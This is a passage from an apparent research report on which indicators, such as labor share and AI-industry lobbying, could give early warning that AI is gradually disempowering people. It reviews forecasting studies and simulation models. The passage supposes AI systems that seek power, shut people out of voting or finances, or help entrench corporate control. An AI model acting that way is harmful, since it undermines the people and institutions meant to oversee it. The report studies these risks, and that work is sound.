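Iskrev and Ritto also used the full seven-shock model to calculate how much each series adds when researchers already have the other six. This is the nearest equivalent to adding one indicator to an existing collection. Wage data cut the uncertainty about how closely wages follow past inflation by 84%, but reduced uncertainty by less than 10% for 18 of the 24 parameters. Inflation data cut the uncertainty about the central bank's response to inflation by 54% and were also useful for several other parameters. An agency might choose the wage series if it knows that the link between wages and past inflation is what matters, but inflation would probably be the better choice if it is unsure which parameter matters.

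*On the sources of information about latent variables in DSGE models* (Iskrev 2019) extends this work to variables that nobody measures. It shows how to compare the information that different series provide about such a variable. The same method could compare lobbying disclosures with opinion polls as evidence about political influence. *On the Sources of Information in the Moment Structure of Dynamic Macroeconomic Models* (Iskrev 2022) identifies which features of the data carry the information about each parameter. A further manuscript by Iskrev measures how much uncertainty falls from prior to posterior and divides that reduction between slow and fast movements in the data. If nearly all the information about a feedback came from slow movements, monthly surveys would add little to yearly ones.

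### Simulated crowds and epidemics

Agent-based models simulate many individuals who follow their own rules and affect one another. They are a natural choice for a synthetic society, and researchers have begun to combine them with data assimilation. In *Dynamic calibration of agent-based models using data assimilation* (2016), Ward, Evans and Malleson used pedestrian counts to estimate how many people were in the center of Leeds, England. In 2020, Malleson and colleagues ran identical-twin tests on a simulated crowd. They tracked the crowd by running many copies of the model and keeping those that best matched the synthetic observations. The number of copies they needed grew exponentially with the number of people, which is a serious obstacle to simulating a country this way.

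Tracking every individual isn't always necessary. Cocucci and colleagues (2022) adjusted an agent-based model of Covid-19 using only daily totals. They estimated the epidemic's current state and key features, first from synthetic data and then from real reports from Buenos Aires. Indicators such as labor share are also aggregates, so this design is more relevant to them than one that tracks individuals.

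These studies set out to test whether the method could recover the truth, not to rank types of data. In epidemiology, Pei and colleagues went further in *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation* (2021), using a model of disease spreading between places to choose where to monitor. Because flu returns every year, they could test their network on influenza data from 35 US states, and it gave better short-term forecasts than networks chosen by population or travel.

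### Conditional trees

Researchers can also rank indicators without a model, by asking people how much each answer would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with questions about AI risk in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They then suggested earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate.

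The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise yes-or-no questions and used quick forecasts to select a small number for closer study. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts gave the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The score for an event *c*, with *U* standing for extinction, is

score = [*H*(*U*) − *P*(*c*) × *H*(*U* if *c*) − *P*(not *c*) × *H*(*U* if not *c*)] / *H*(*U*)

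where *P* is probability and *H* is entropy. A question that would settle the matter completely scores 100%, and one that would change nothing scores zero. McCaslin and colleagues call the top line the "value of information", but it is the expected information gain, because it doesn't depend on any decision.

For example, one superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave a 0.5% chance to an event in which AI systems shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life. If that event happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% for the numbers to be consistent. This gives the event a score of 25%, which is very high for something the forecaster considered so unlikely.

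The highest-scoring questions for each group included these:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes over a million unintended deaths and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting certain housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
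| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts think alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The event in the second row is the closest to gradual disempowerment. Its conditions include AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It ranked first among the 2030 questions in both groups, but the superforecasters' 3.6% comes mostly from one person who scored it at 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%.

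Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences in average score between questions was statistically significant. The selection stage was also unreliable. As a check, the team had included two questions chosen at random from those that both groups' quick forecasts had placed in the bottom half. One of these, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. Other good questions may have been dropped at this stage.

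The evidence for the general approach is better than the evidence for the ranking. On average, the 2030 questions from the interviews were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, a statistically significant difference. People who look for informative questions therefore seem to find better ones than people who follow what is popular. Similarly, the most widely reported AI statistics may not be the most useful.

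### What beliefs can't settle

The ranking depends on who answers. The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%, and different events would change each group's mind. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found the same split. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment research, while the skeptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. An agency using this method would have to decide whose uncertainty to reduce.

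Even the direction of a change can be unclear. The experts thought that extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post objected that such a shock could also push governments to act. The institute agreed that this was possible and pointed to a related study, with many of the same participants, in which the worried group said that a series of increasingly destructive AI incidents would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly because of the response it would provoke. A model of society would have to represent both effects explicitly, as a reinforcing loop and an opposing one, and researchers could then look for an indicator that distinguishes them.

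The scores also use people's own estimates of how likely each event is, and these can be consistently wrong. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that language models later achieved on three tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts gave higher probabilities, of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, but also underestimated progress. Someone who thinks an event is nearly impossible will usually give it a low score, even if it is likely and would be very revealing.

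The institute has opened questions about its four most informative indicators to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting website where people estimate how each indicator would change the probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the 2030 questions resolve, whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they expected. This would be like comparing an OSSE's prediction with the real instrument's performance.

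Conditional trees could also supply inputs to an OSSE instead of replacing it. Interviews could produce a list of candidate indicators and a range of plausible coupling strengths, and the simulation could then calculate how much each indicator would narrow that range. People would no longer have to guess how informative a statistic is, which is hard when several feedbacks affect it at once.

### Parameters with little history

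Economists have much more data than anyone studying AI's effects on society, but they still can't estimate every parameter in their models well. *Estimating Dynamic Macroeconomic Models* examined a standard model using 158 quarters of euro-area data from 1970 to 2009. The data only weakly constrained some parameters, so their estimates depended largely on the prior.

With 150 observations of Iskrev and Ritto's best set, the central bank's response to inflation could be estimated to within about 0.30, when the true value was 2.03. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations. By a rough calculation, three years of quarterly data would therefore leave an error about 3.5 times as large, or roughly 1.1, which is half the value itself. If a single coupling strength had an error of that relative size, it would usually be impossible to tell whether a loop gain is above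 or below 1. This is a favorable case, because it uses the best of 35 sets and assumes the model is exactly right.

Good priors can compensate for some of the missing data. Parslow, Cressie and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Learning and Predictability in a Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Model*, studied plankton at a station in the Pacific where measurements were sparse, noisy and irregular. They took their priors from published studies of individual species and tested the method with twin experiments. They could estimate the state of the ecosystem and some of the parameters, and make useful long-term forecasts. Someone modeling AI and society could take priors from research on lobbying or on earlier waves of automation. Those priors should be much wider, because a plankton species grows in much the same way from one decade to the next, while AI may change how money turns into political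 influence.

Researchers can still rank indicators without a long history of data, but they can't test the ranking on past data as Pei and colleagues did with flu. The macroeconomic results suggest using such a ranking cautiously, by rejecting indicators that do badly under almost every plausible set of coupling strengths and treating small differences among the rest as ties.

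## What model could stand in for the true society?

An OSSE of society needs a nature run, and no existing model of AI and society is ready to serve as one. Several cover part of what is needed, and their equations show what a builder would have to add.

### What the nature run has to contain

The model must include whatever each tested indicator measures. To test whether lobbying disclosures are worth collecting, it needs separate variables for lobbying money and political influence, because the disclosures matter only for what they reveal about influence. If a single "power" variable represented both, lobbying data would appear to measure influence perfectly.

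Builders also have to know how strongly each variable affects the others, since these coupling strengths are the true values that the assimilating model is meant to recover. Builders choose the strengths themselves in a model made of equations, but they would have to measure them in a simulation of many interacting people, where nobody chooses them. They could run the simulation twice with the same random events, raise one quantity slightly in the second run, and record how much the others change.

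The simulated society needs random shocks of a realistic size, because the climate-tipping tests showed that observations can reveal more when a system is disturbed. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations* (2024), for example, adds random disasters, wars and migrations to a model of a pre-industrial society. The simulated society also needs realistic delays. A law passed this year may be a response to unemployment four years ago, and a model without that delay would make the link between them look much easier to detect.

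Finally, the model's past should resemble the historical record in general behavior, such as how fast labor share drifts and how much it varies from year to year. This is a reasonable test of the parts of the model with long records, such as wages and public trust, but a much weaker test of the parts that involve AI, which have only a few years of data.

### A model of concentrating power

The candidate that comes closest to representing the loop between labor, money and politics is a simulation that a writer published on an online forum in 2026. It describes how AI companies could gain economic power faster than governments respond.

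In the model, the companies' share of power grows with their lead in AI capability, their market share, and how much of the value of displaced labor they capture. Another parameter sets how much a company's current lead helps it extend that lead. The capability trend is based on measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025, METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months.

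Society's reaction has three parts:

- **Awareness** rises along an S-shaped curve as unemployment becomes visible, with a delay of 1.5 years.
- **Policy** follows awareness after another 2.5 years. A further parameter sets how well the new laws work.
- **Elite capture** grows with the companies' share of power, up to a ceiling. The companies spend more on lobbying and weaken laws through exemptions, poor enforcement and jobs for former officials.

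The last two combine as follows:

net reaction = policy strength × (1 − elite capture)

If policy strength is 0.5 and capture is 0.2, the net reaction is 0.4. If capture rises to 0.9 under the same law, the net reaction falls to 0.05. The writer calls this the "reaction illusion", because a government can appear to be responding while almost nothing restrains the companies. The writer also suggests that the net reaction could turn negative, but the formula allows that only if capture exceeds 1. Anyone building a model in which companies turn laws to their own advantage would need to allow for a negative reaction explicitly.

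The two delays add up to four years. If the companies' share grew by 20% a year, it would double in that time, so a law designed for the original problem would apply to one twice as large. The policy delay is, if anything, too short, since the writer's two historical examples, the European Union's data protection regulation and the US Sherman Antitrust Act, took four and six years.

In the base case, the chance to intervene ends in about 2027. The companies reach 60% of power, which the writer chose as the crisis point, between about 2031 and 2041, depending on how quickly AI displaces workers. By then the net reaction is below 8% in every scenario. The writer expects the direction to be right but says the dates could easily be wrong by three to five years. The dates deserve little weight because they depend on elite capture, the mechanism that the writer describes as the least empirically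 grounded part of the model.

The writer set the capture rate from the growth in lobbying. OpenAI's spending rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, and Nvidia's rose almost fivefold in a year. These figures measure what companies spend, but the equation requires the effect of that spending on laws. If lobbying tripled, capture might rise from 0.10 to 0.30 or only to 0.12, and the spending data would be the same in both cases.

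The most valuable indicator for this model would therefore constrain the coupling between the companies' power and elite capture. It would have to distinguish a weak law from a strong law that companies have undermined. A policy strength of 0.8 with capture of 0.75 gives a net reaction of 0.2, and so does a strength of 0.25 with capture of 0.2. Lobbying totals can't separate these cases, but a measure of how strict the laws are on paper might if it were combined with a measure of how often agencies enforce them.

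A builder could reuse much of this structure but would have to add random shocks, because the model's trends are smooth. The model also treats the AI companies as roughly one bloc and leaves out limits on energy. Culture enters mainly through awareness of unemployment, so the model has no variable that a survey of reliance on AI for information could measure.

### Models of reliance and lost skills

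A second model covers some of that missing ground. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe a loop in which people rely on AI, their own thinking suffers, the quality of what they write falls, and developers train the next AI models on that writing. The model has three variables: human cognitive ability (*H*), data quality (*Q*) and AI capability (*M*). Their rates of change are

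change in *H* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + outside help for people

change in *Q* = *cH* − *dA* + outside help for data

change in *M* = *eQ* − *fS* + outside help for AI

Here *u* is reliance on AI, from 0 to 1. *A* is contamination of the data by AI output, proportional to *u* × *M*. *S* is the resulting noise in AI training, proportional to *A*. The other letters are fixed positive numbers. Outside help includes education, data curation and better AI design.

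Wu and colleagues identify three regimes. When reliance is low, human ability, data quality and AI capability grow together. When reliance is moderate and there is enough outside help, all three settle at an acceptable level. When reliance is high and there is little help, human ability and data quality decline, while AI capability settles at a poor level with little diversity. They report that the acceptable equilibrium becomes unstable once reliance passes a critical threshold.

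The equations as printed don't produce such a threshold. At any fixed reliance above zero, they have exactly one equilibrium, and it is always stable. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and people get no outside help, the level at which human ability settles falls severely but smoothly as *u* rises, from 9 when *u* is 0.1 to 1 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9. In their simulation, Wu and colleagues placed the threshold where the slope of the data-quality curve changed most, which is not a point where the system becomes unstable.

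The printed loop is also incomplete, because neither *Q* nor *M* appears in the equation for *H*. AI capability therefore never affects human ability, and no indicator could reveal the strength of a link that isn't there. A builder could complete the loop by letting reliance change, but the result depends on what changes it:

- If people rely on AI more as it improves, their ability falls, the data get worse and AI capability drops. This loop corrects itself.
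- If people rely on AI more as their own ability falls, they lose more ability and rely on it even more. This loop reinforces itself.

Both are plausible, and an agency would want an indicator that could tell them apart. A survey of how much people use AI would not be enough, since use rises in both cases. The agency would also need to test what people can do without AI.

Wu and colleagues say that their model is conceptual and that they have not validated it quantitatively. The model is useful for suggesting variables, but its regimes are not evidence about where a real society would tip.

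Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a similar decline inside government. The paper imagines a future with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work. Officials are under pressure to react to whatever is most visible, so they hand more decisions to AI and gradually lose the ability to make those decisions themselves. In the model, human decision-making capacity *C* changes each year as follows:

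*C* next year = *C* × (1 − *δD* − *α* if the capacity goes unused)

*D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing and forgotten skills. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year, and about 3.5% is left after 18 years. Lower capacity also leads officials to delegate more, which lowers capacity further.

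Sahoo tests slow, medium and fast rates of decline, and the point of no return always comes, after anywhere from 8 to 50 years. This follows from the equation. Nothing in it can raise *C*, so varying the rates only changes how long the decline takes. Sahoo nevertheless treats the result as a sign that the conclusion is robust. One of the paper's charts shows capacity recovering after major reforms, but the printed equation cannot produce a recovery.

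The historical check is weak too. Sahoo classifies some US federal spending as preventive and finds that it fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The decline may show that governments neglect prevention after a crisis, but most of it happened when officials were barely delegating to AI, so it isn't evidence of what happens when they do. The paper also gives these sums as about 86% and 52% of total federal spending, which is impossible because the government spends trillions.

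### Modeling the economy in more detail

Economists have better-developed equations for labor share. In a task-based model, each job is a bundle of tasks, and firms assign each task to workers or machines. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) combines this approach with a model of how knowledge accumulates. In simulations across a wide range of parameters, labor share depended strongly on capital per worker, while wages rose with the stock of knowledge.

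A simpler textbook formula shows why capital per worker matters. It uses the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines:

capital income ÷ labor income = *k* × (capital per worker)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose labor share is 60% and capital per worker doubles. If *σ* is 1.5, labor share falls to about 54%. If *σ* is 0.8, it rises to about 64%, because extra machines make workers scarcer and more valuable. One parameter decides whether investment in automation hurts labor's share or helps it, so a nature run with only one value of *σ* would settle an important question in advance.

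Tritsaris also found that wages and labor share aren't directly linked, and that different policies can influence each separately. Wages can rise while workers receive a smaller share of a fast-growing economy, so the nature run needs both variables. If it had only wages, researchers couldn't test whether an agency that tracked pay alone would miss a growing concentration of income. The model covers production and knowledge, so a builder would still have to connect it to politics and culture.

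Agent-based simulations offer more detail. In *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), large language models simulate the members of a small society. Its 30 households shop, travel around a 10-by-10 grid and post on social media. Each has levels of stress from hunger, tiredness, lack of money, poor sleep and crowding, through which one part of its life can affect another. For example, someone who finds a restaurant crowded may complain online, which could discourage other customers.

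The experiment covered nine simulated days, including a three-day, 40% discount on pizza. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to reproduce a pattern from real data, in which online attention brings in customers but has a smaller effect as it grows. They fitted the curve

daily sales = *a* × posts² + *b* × posts + *c*

to ten runs with each of four language models. A negative *a* means that the effect levels off. All four models gave a negative *a*, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the stress levels and gave the households their raw experiences instead.

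However, the size of the effect depended heavily on the language model. The estimate of *a* was −0.42 with Llama 3.1 and −0.085 with Qwen3.6, a fivefold difference even though the society's rules and the pizza discount were the same. Reproducing the general pattern is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has the right coupling strengths, and the choice of language model would become a hidden assumption in any OSSE built this way.

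EconSimulacra has no government, elections or lobbying, and nine days is too short for any of the feedbacks in the gradual disempowerment thesis to develop. Its approach could still help an OSSE simulate survey errors, because simulated people can misunderstand a question or forget how often they used AI. Those errors could be more realistic than random numbers added to the true values. Researchers would first have to check that simulated people make the same mistakes as real ones.

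### How older models of society have held up

Models of unrest and collapse are older than models of AI's effects, and researchers have had more time to compare them with history. One of them, the political stress index, combines three sources of instability:

political stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × financial trouble of the state

Discontent depends on wages, city living and the share of people in their twenties. Competition among elites depends on their number and income. The state's financial trouble depends on its debt and on public distrust. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed the index in 1991, and Peter Turchin later added equations to estimate quantities that historians lack data on, such as the number of elites.

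Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, chose the model partly because it had correctly predicted unrest in the United States. When they applied it to Polish data going back to 1950, the index rose steeply from 1970 and peaked as communism fell. But the same calculation implied that 93% of Poles belonged to the elite in the 1990s. When they adjusted the starting point to fit recent numbers, the elite share became negative in earlier decades.

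The fault is in the equation for the elite share, *e*:

change in *e* = *μ* × (*w*₀ − *w*) / *w*

Here *w* is wages relative to output per person, *w*₀ is the level at which people stop trying to move up, and *μ* sets how fast they move. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the elite share, *e*, so *e* can rise above 100% or fall below zero. With *μ* at 0.1, *w*₀ at 1 and *w* constant at 0.5, *e* would grow by 10 percentage points a year, and a society that began with 10% elites would be entirely elite after nine years. Stachowiak and Pasek concluded that the equations are not well-posed and proposed an extra factor that keeps the share within limits.

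The model's results also depended heavily on the parameter *μ*, for which Turchin had used two values, 0.002 and 0.1, with little explanation. In one comparison over the same 25 years of Polish data, the elite share grew by 3% with the smaller value and quadrupled with the larger. Stachowiak and Pasek also compared the modeled elites with direct data on Polish professions and salaries since the 1990s and found no resemblance.

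They suspect the variable does measure something, perhaps resentment that builds up over years of low pay. If they are right, an OSSE based on the original model would test the wrong indicator. It might favor counting lawyers and senior managers when a survey of resentment would be more useful. Builders should therefore compare each variable with its real counterpart before trusting a nature run, because a model can produce a plausible final result from impossible intermediate values.

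Researchers can use Human and Nature Dynamics (HANDY), a model of social collapse, to test directly whether they can recover a society's hidden parameters. It has four equations, for workers ("Commoners"), Elites, natural resources and accumulated wealth. Commoners turn natural resources into wealth, and each Elite consumes many times as much as a Commoner. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), the original study found two kinds of collapse. In one, people use up their natural resources. In the other, the Elites consume so much that the Commoners starve.

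Karpovich (2023), in *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two*, generated artificial histories from HANDY, added errors (usually about 2%), and tried to recover from one to all twelve of the model's parameters at once. These were identical-twin tests, with far better data than any real society provides. Even so, the estimates could go badly wrong when the starting guesses were too far from the truth, often by a factor of about two.

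How accurately inequality could be estimated, meaning how many times more an Elite consumes than a Commoner, depended on the kind of collapse. When resources ran out, the estimate was often wrong by up to 50%. In that scenario the Elites take about the same share of the remaining wealth whether they consume 10 or 200 times as much as a Commoner, so the data hardly change. When the Elites caused the collapse, the estimate was usually within 20%, because inequality affected when their consumption peaked. Both estimates used the same four data series, so an OSSE that simulated only one of these societies could easily misjudge how useful those series are for estimating inequality.

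Karpovich then fitted a larger version, HANDY2, to world population and energy use from 1800 to 2020. Of 69 attempts to estimate its 22 parameters, 50 fitted the data satisfactorily but gave different estimates, so the data could not single out one set of parameters. Karpovich also had no historical count of Elites, so she created one of the five data series by assuming that there was one Elite for every hundred Commoners.

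A model's structure can also determine its outcome, whatever its parameters. Mathematicians have proved that HANDY always produces a population crash if the Elites' growth rate per person never falls below the Commoners', and that the same is true of many other models with the same general features. A good fit to the past wouldn't show whether a real society has those features.

### Societies that fight back

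*Why do we need social singularity?* similarly argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes risks worse and treat people as onlookers while AI spreads. History suggests that people will resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. People may also reject a technology simply because they feel it is taking away their freedom. The European Union, China and the United States are likely to respond differently because their laws and worker protections differ.

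The "social singularity" in the title is a sudden change in society caused by people's expectations about AI, before the technology itself arrives. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may force governments to restrict it, and their belief would then help prevent the takeover.

The critique is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether the economy, culture and state could correct one another and give reasons to doubt it. Some of the critique's examples don't support strong correction. It acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. It also predicts that people whose jobs depend on AI companies will defend them, which would be another reinforcing loop. It gives no numbers and says it has no systematic procedure for building scenarios.

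It is still right about the models. Sahoo's equation includes no recovery. The forum writer's simulation includes a public reaction, but the writer concedes it may underestimate how much opposition elite capture would provoke. Researchers using only models like these would never find out whether an indicator can detect a society correcting itself.

Some nature runs should therefore include strong corrective feedback. If a reinforcing loop with gain *G* and an opposing loop with strength *B* act on the same quantity, an initial change of one unit eventually becomes

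total change = 1 / (1 − *G* + *B*)

provided that the effects die out. A loop gain of 1.16 would run away on its own. With an opposing strength of 0.4, the change would settle at about 4.2 units, which is still large but not unlimited. With an opposing strength of only 0.1, it would still run away. An indicator that measured *G* perfectly but revealed nothing about *B* couldn't tell these two societies apart.

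Delays make this harder, because if a strong correction takes four years to begin, labor share and lobbying would look the same during those years as in a society with no correction. The first differences would appear in protests, union membership or support for new laws, so those indicators could be the most useful ones in a society that eventually corrects and almost useless in one that doesn't.

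Other nature runs should have no runaway loop. Suppose better AI lowers labor share and also gives AI companies more money for lobbying, but neither change affects the other. The two series would move together as they would in a feedback loop, even though the true loop gain is zero. If the assimilating model produced a high-confidence estimate of 0.9 for the gain, researchers would know that this combination of data and model can produce a false alarm.

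An initial set of nature runs might look like this:

| Nature run | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway | Economic power weakens laws, which adds to economic power | Whether an indicator gives early warning |
| Late correction | The same loop operates, but the public reacts strongly after several years | Whether an indicator shows that a correction is coming |
| Common cause | Better AI lowers labor share and increases lobbying, with no loop between them | Whether an indicator gives a false alarm |
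| Skill loss | People who rely on AI lose skills and then rely on it more | Whether economic indicators miss a cultural loop |
| Anticipation | Voters and firms react to forecasts about AI before its effects arrive | Whether the assimilating model mistakes a reaction for a cause |

These societies differ in what affects what. Changing the parameters of a single model can't produce such differences, because no choice of parameters will add a link the model lacks. Sahoo's three rates of decline, for example, gave very different dates but the same ending.

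Several model structures also reduce the twin problem, because researchers can use one as the nature run and another as the assimilating model. Five structures give 20 such pairs. For ranking indicators, five small models with different assumptions about how society works would probably be more useful than one enormous simulation.

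## Which indicators are candidates, and what would each report?

To test an indicator in a simulated society, researchers have to decide which of the model's variables it measures, what else affects it and how large its errors are. Labor share is the easiest candidate because it has a long record and its errors are fairly well known. The AI industry's political spending and people's reliance on AI for information relate more closely to the couplings that nobody can estimate yet, but their records are short and their definitions vary widely. Most available figures are for the United States.

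### Labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports a labor share of 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of US gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau publishes a first estimate about five weeks after each quarter ends and a revised one about four weeks later. The series covers 319 quarters, far more than any other candidate.

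The revisions give a rough idea of the measurement error. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a later figure of 53.7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its second-quarter estimate from 52.9% to 52.8%. The typical size of these revisions is 0.3 points, a reasonable starting value for an OSSE, though it is based on only two revisions. The third-quarter fall from 52.8% to 52.7% is too small to distinguish from no change.

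Definitions make a larger difference. By the Commerce Department's measure, employees' pay and benefits were only 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Commerce figure covers the whole economy and counts only employees, while the Bureau adds an estimate for the self-employed. If researchers used the same series throughout, a constant gap of three points would have little effect on an estimate of a feedback, which depends on changes in the share.

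The estimate for the self-employed could matter more. The Bureau can't separate their income from work from their income as owners, so it assumes they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector. If they worked 8% of all hours (an invented figure), their assumed pay would make up about 4.2 points of labor share. If AI then cut their true hourly pay by a quarter but didn't affect employees' pay, workers would lose about one point of national output, and the published labor share would hardly change.

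In the model, the corresponding variable is labor's share of income. The observation operator looks trivial, because the reading is supposed to equal the variable, but three quantities determine it:

labor share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

The price term had a large effect in the second quarter of 2026. The August issue of *Productivity and Costs* shows hourly pay growing at an annual rate of 2.7%, output per hour at 1.4% and the price of output at 7.0%. Those rates imply that labor share fell about 0.7 points in three months. If prices had risen at their 2025 rate of 2.4%, with pay and productivity growth unchanged, it would have fallen less than 0.2 points. Most of the drop therefore came from higher inflation, and anyone using a model of society that omits inflation would have to attribute it to something else, quite possibly AI. If we treat price shocks of this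 size as a representativeness error of 0.6 points and combine it with the 0.3 points from revisions, the total observation error is about 0.7 points a quarter.

Other causes affect the labor share more slowly. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) gives averages of 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020. Economists often blame globalization and the market power of very large firms for the decline. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the decline since the pandemic resembles those around earlier recessions.

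Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a new set of trackers, includes 12 national indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. The Lab classifies only two as strong evidence, including capital's share of income, which rises as labor's falls, because it has kept growing. The Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation when it considers all 12 together. Capital's share was growing long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so an assimilating model would need to include the older trend, or it would overestimate AI's effect by attributing the whole trend to AI.

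Even a perfectly measured fall in labor share can mislead, because workers' buying power may be rising at the same time. Labor share set record lows in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so an alarm based on it would have sounded in both. But inflation-adjusted hourly pay was falling at an annual rate of 3.3% in the second quarter, while in the third it was 0.7% higher than a year earlier.

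Whether a falling labor share weakens people politically depends on who receives the rest of the income. That income goes to owners as profits, interest or rent, and the statistic doesn't separate an AI company's profits from a landlord's rent. Labor share can help estimate how strongly AI affects the division of income, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the income then buys political influence.

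### Lobbying and election spending

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports, which Congress publishes about three weeks after the quarter ends. The nonprofit OpenSecrets and other watchdogs add up the spending they report. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The law has required quarterly reports since 2008, but the useful history is much shorter because none of the three companies had a federal lobbyist four years ago.

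The total for AI lobbying depends mostly on which companies count as the AI industry. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reported $20 million for 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reported more than $53 million for all lobbying related to AI, whoever paid for it, which is about 20 times the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI.

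These totals differ in growth rate as well as in size, and an estimate of a coupling strength depends on growth. If the ratio between them were constant, a model could correct for it by rescaling. The third row below comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Who counts | Period in 2026 | Spending | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
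| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Third quarter | $7.5 million | 61% |
| Anyone lobbying on AI | First quarter | Over $53 million | 36% |
| 11 large companies and their trade associations | First half | $41.8 million | 10% |

The periods differ, which may explain part of the spread, but a researcher's definition of the industry could also decide whether its spending appears to be growing by 10% a year or by 61%. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Counting Meta as an AI company would make it one of the industry's largest lobbyists, but much of its lobbying concerns social media.

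Two counts of the same companies' lobbying spending can also disagree. Issue One's second-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $4.42 million. The Project On Government Oversight found a 23% rise from the second quarter to the third, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, 38% more than Issue One's. The difference may arise because the two groups treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Late reports are a smaller problem. When TikTok's US company filed late, Issue One's total for the half-year rose by $740,000, or less than 2%.

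The definition of lobbying "related to AI" changes over time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a record $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025. Oprysko's $53 million for the next quarter was 36% more than a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. That is higher than the later "record", so the two analyses, both from Bloomberg Government, must have counted different things. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) added lobbying on data centers to its definition, which raised its counts for earlier years. Companies change their labels too. According to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, AI lobbying grew in the late 2010s partly because firms began to call their existing analytics and targeting systems AI.

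A fixed list of companies solves the labeling problem but gradually goes out of date. Oprysko reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time. A sensible compromise would be to publish one series for a fixed list and another for everyone who lobbies on AI, and to recalculate all past values whenever the definition changes.

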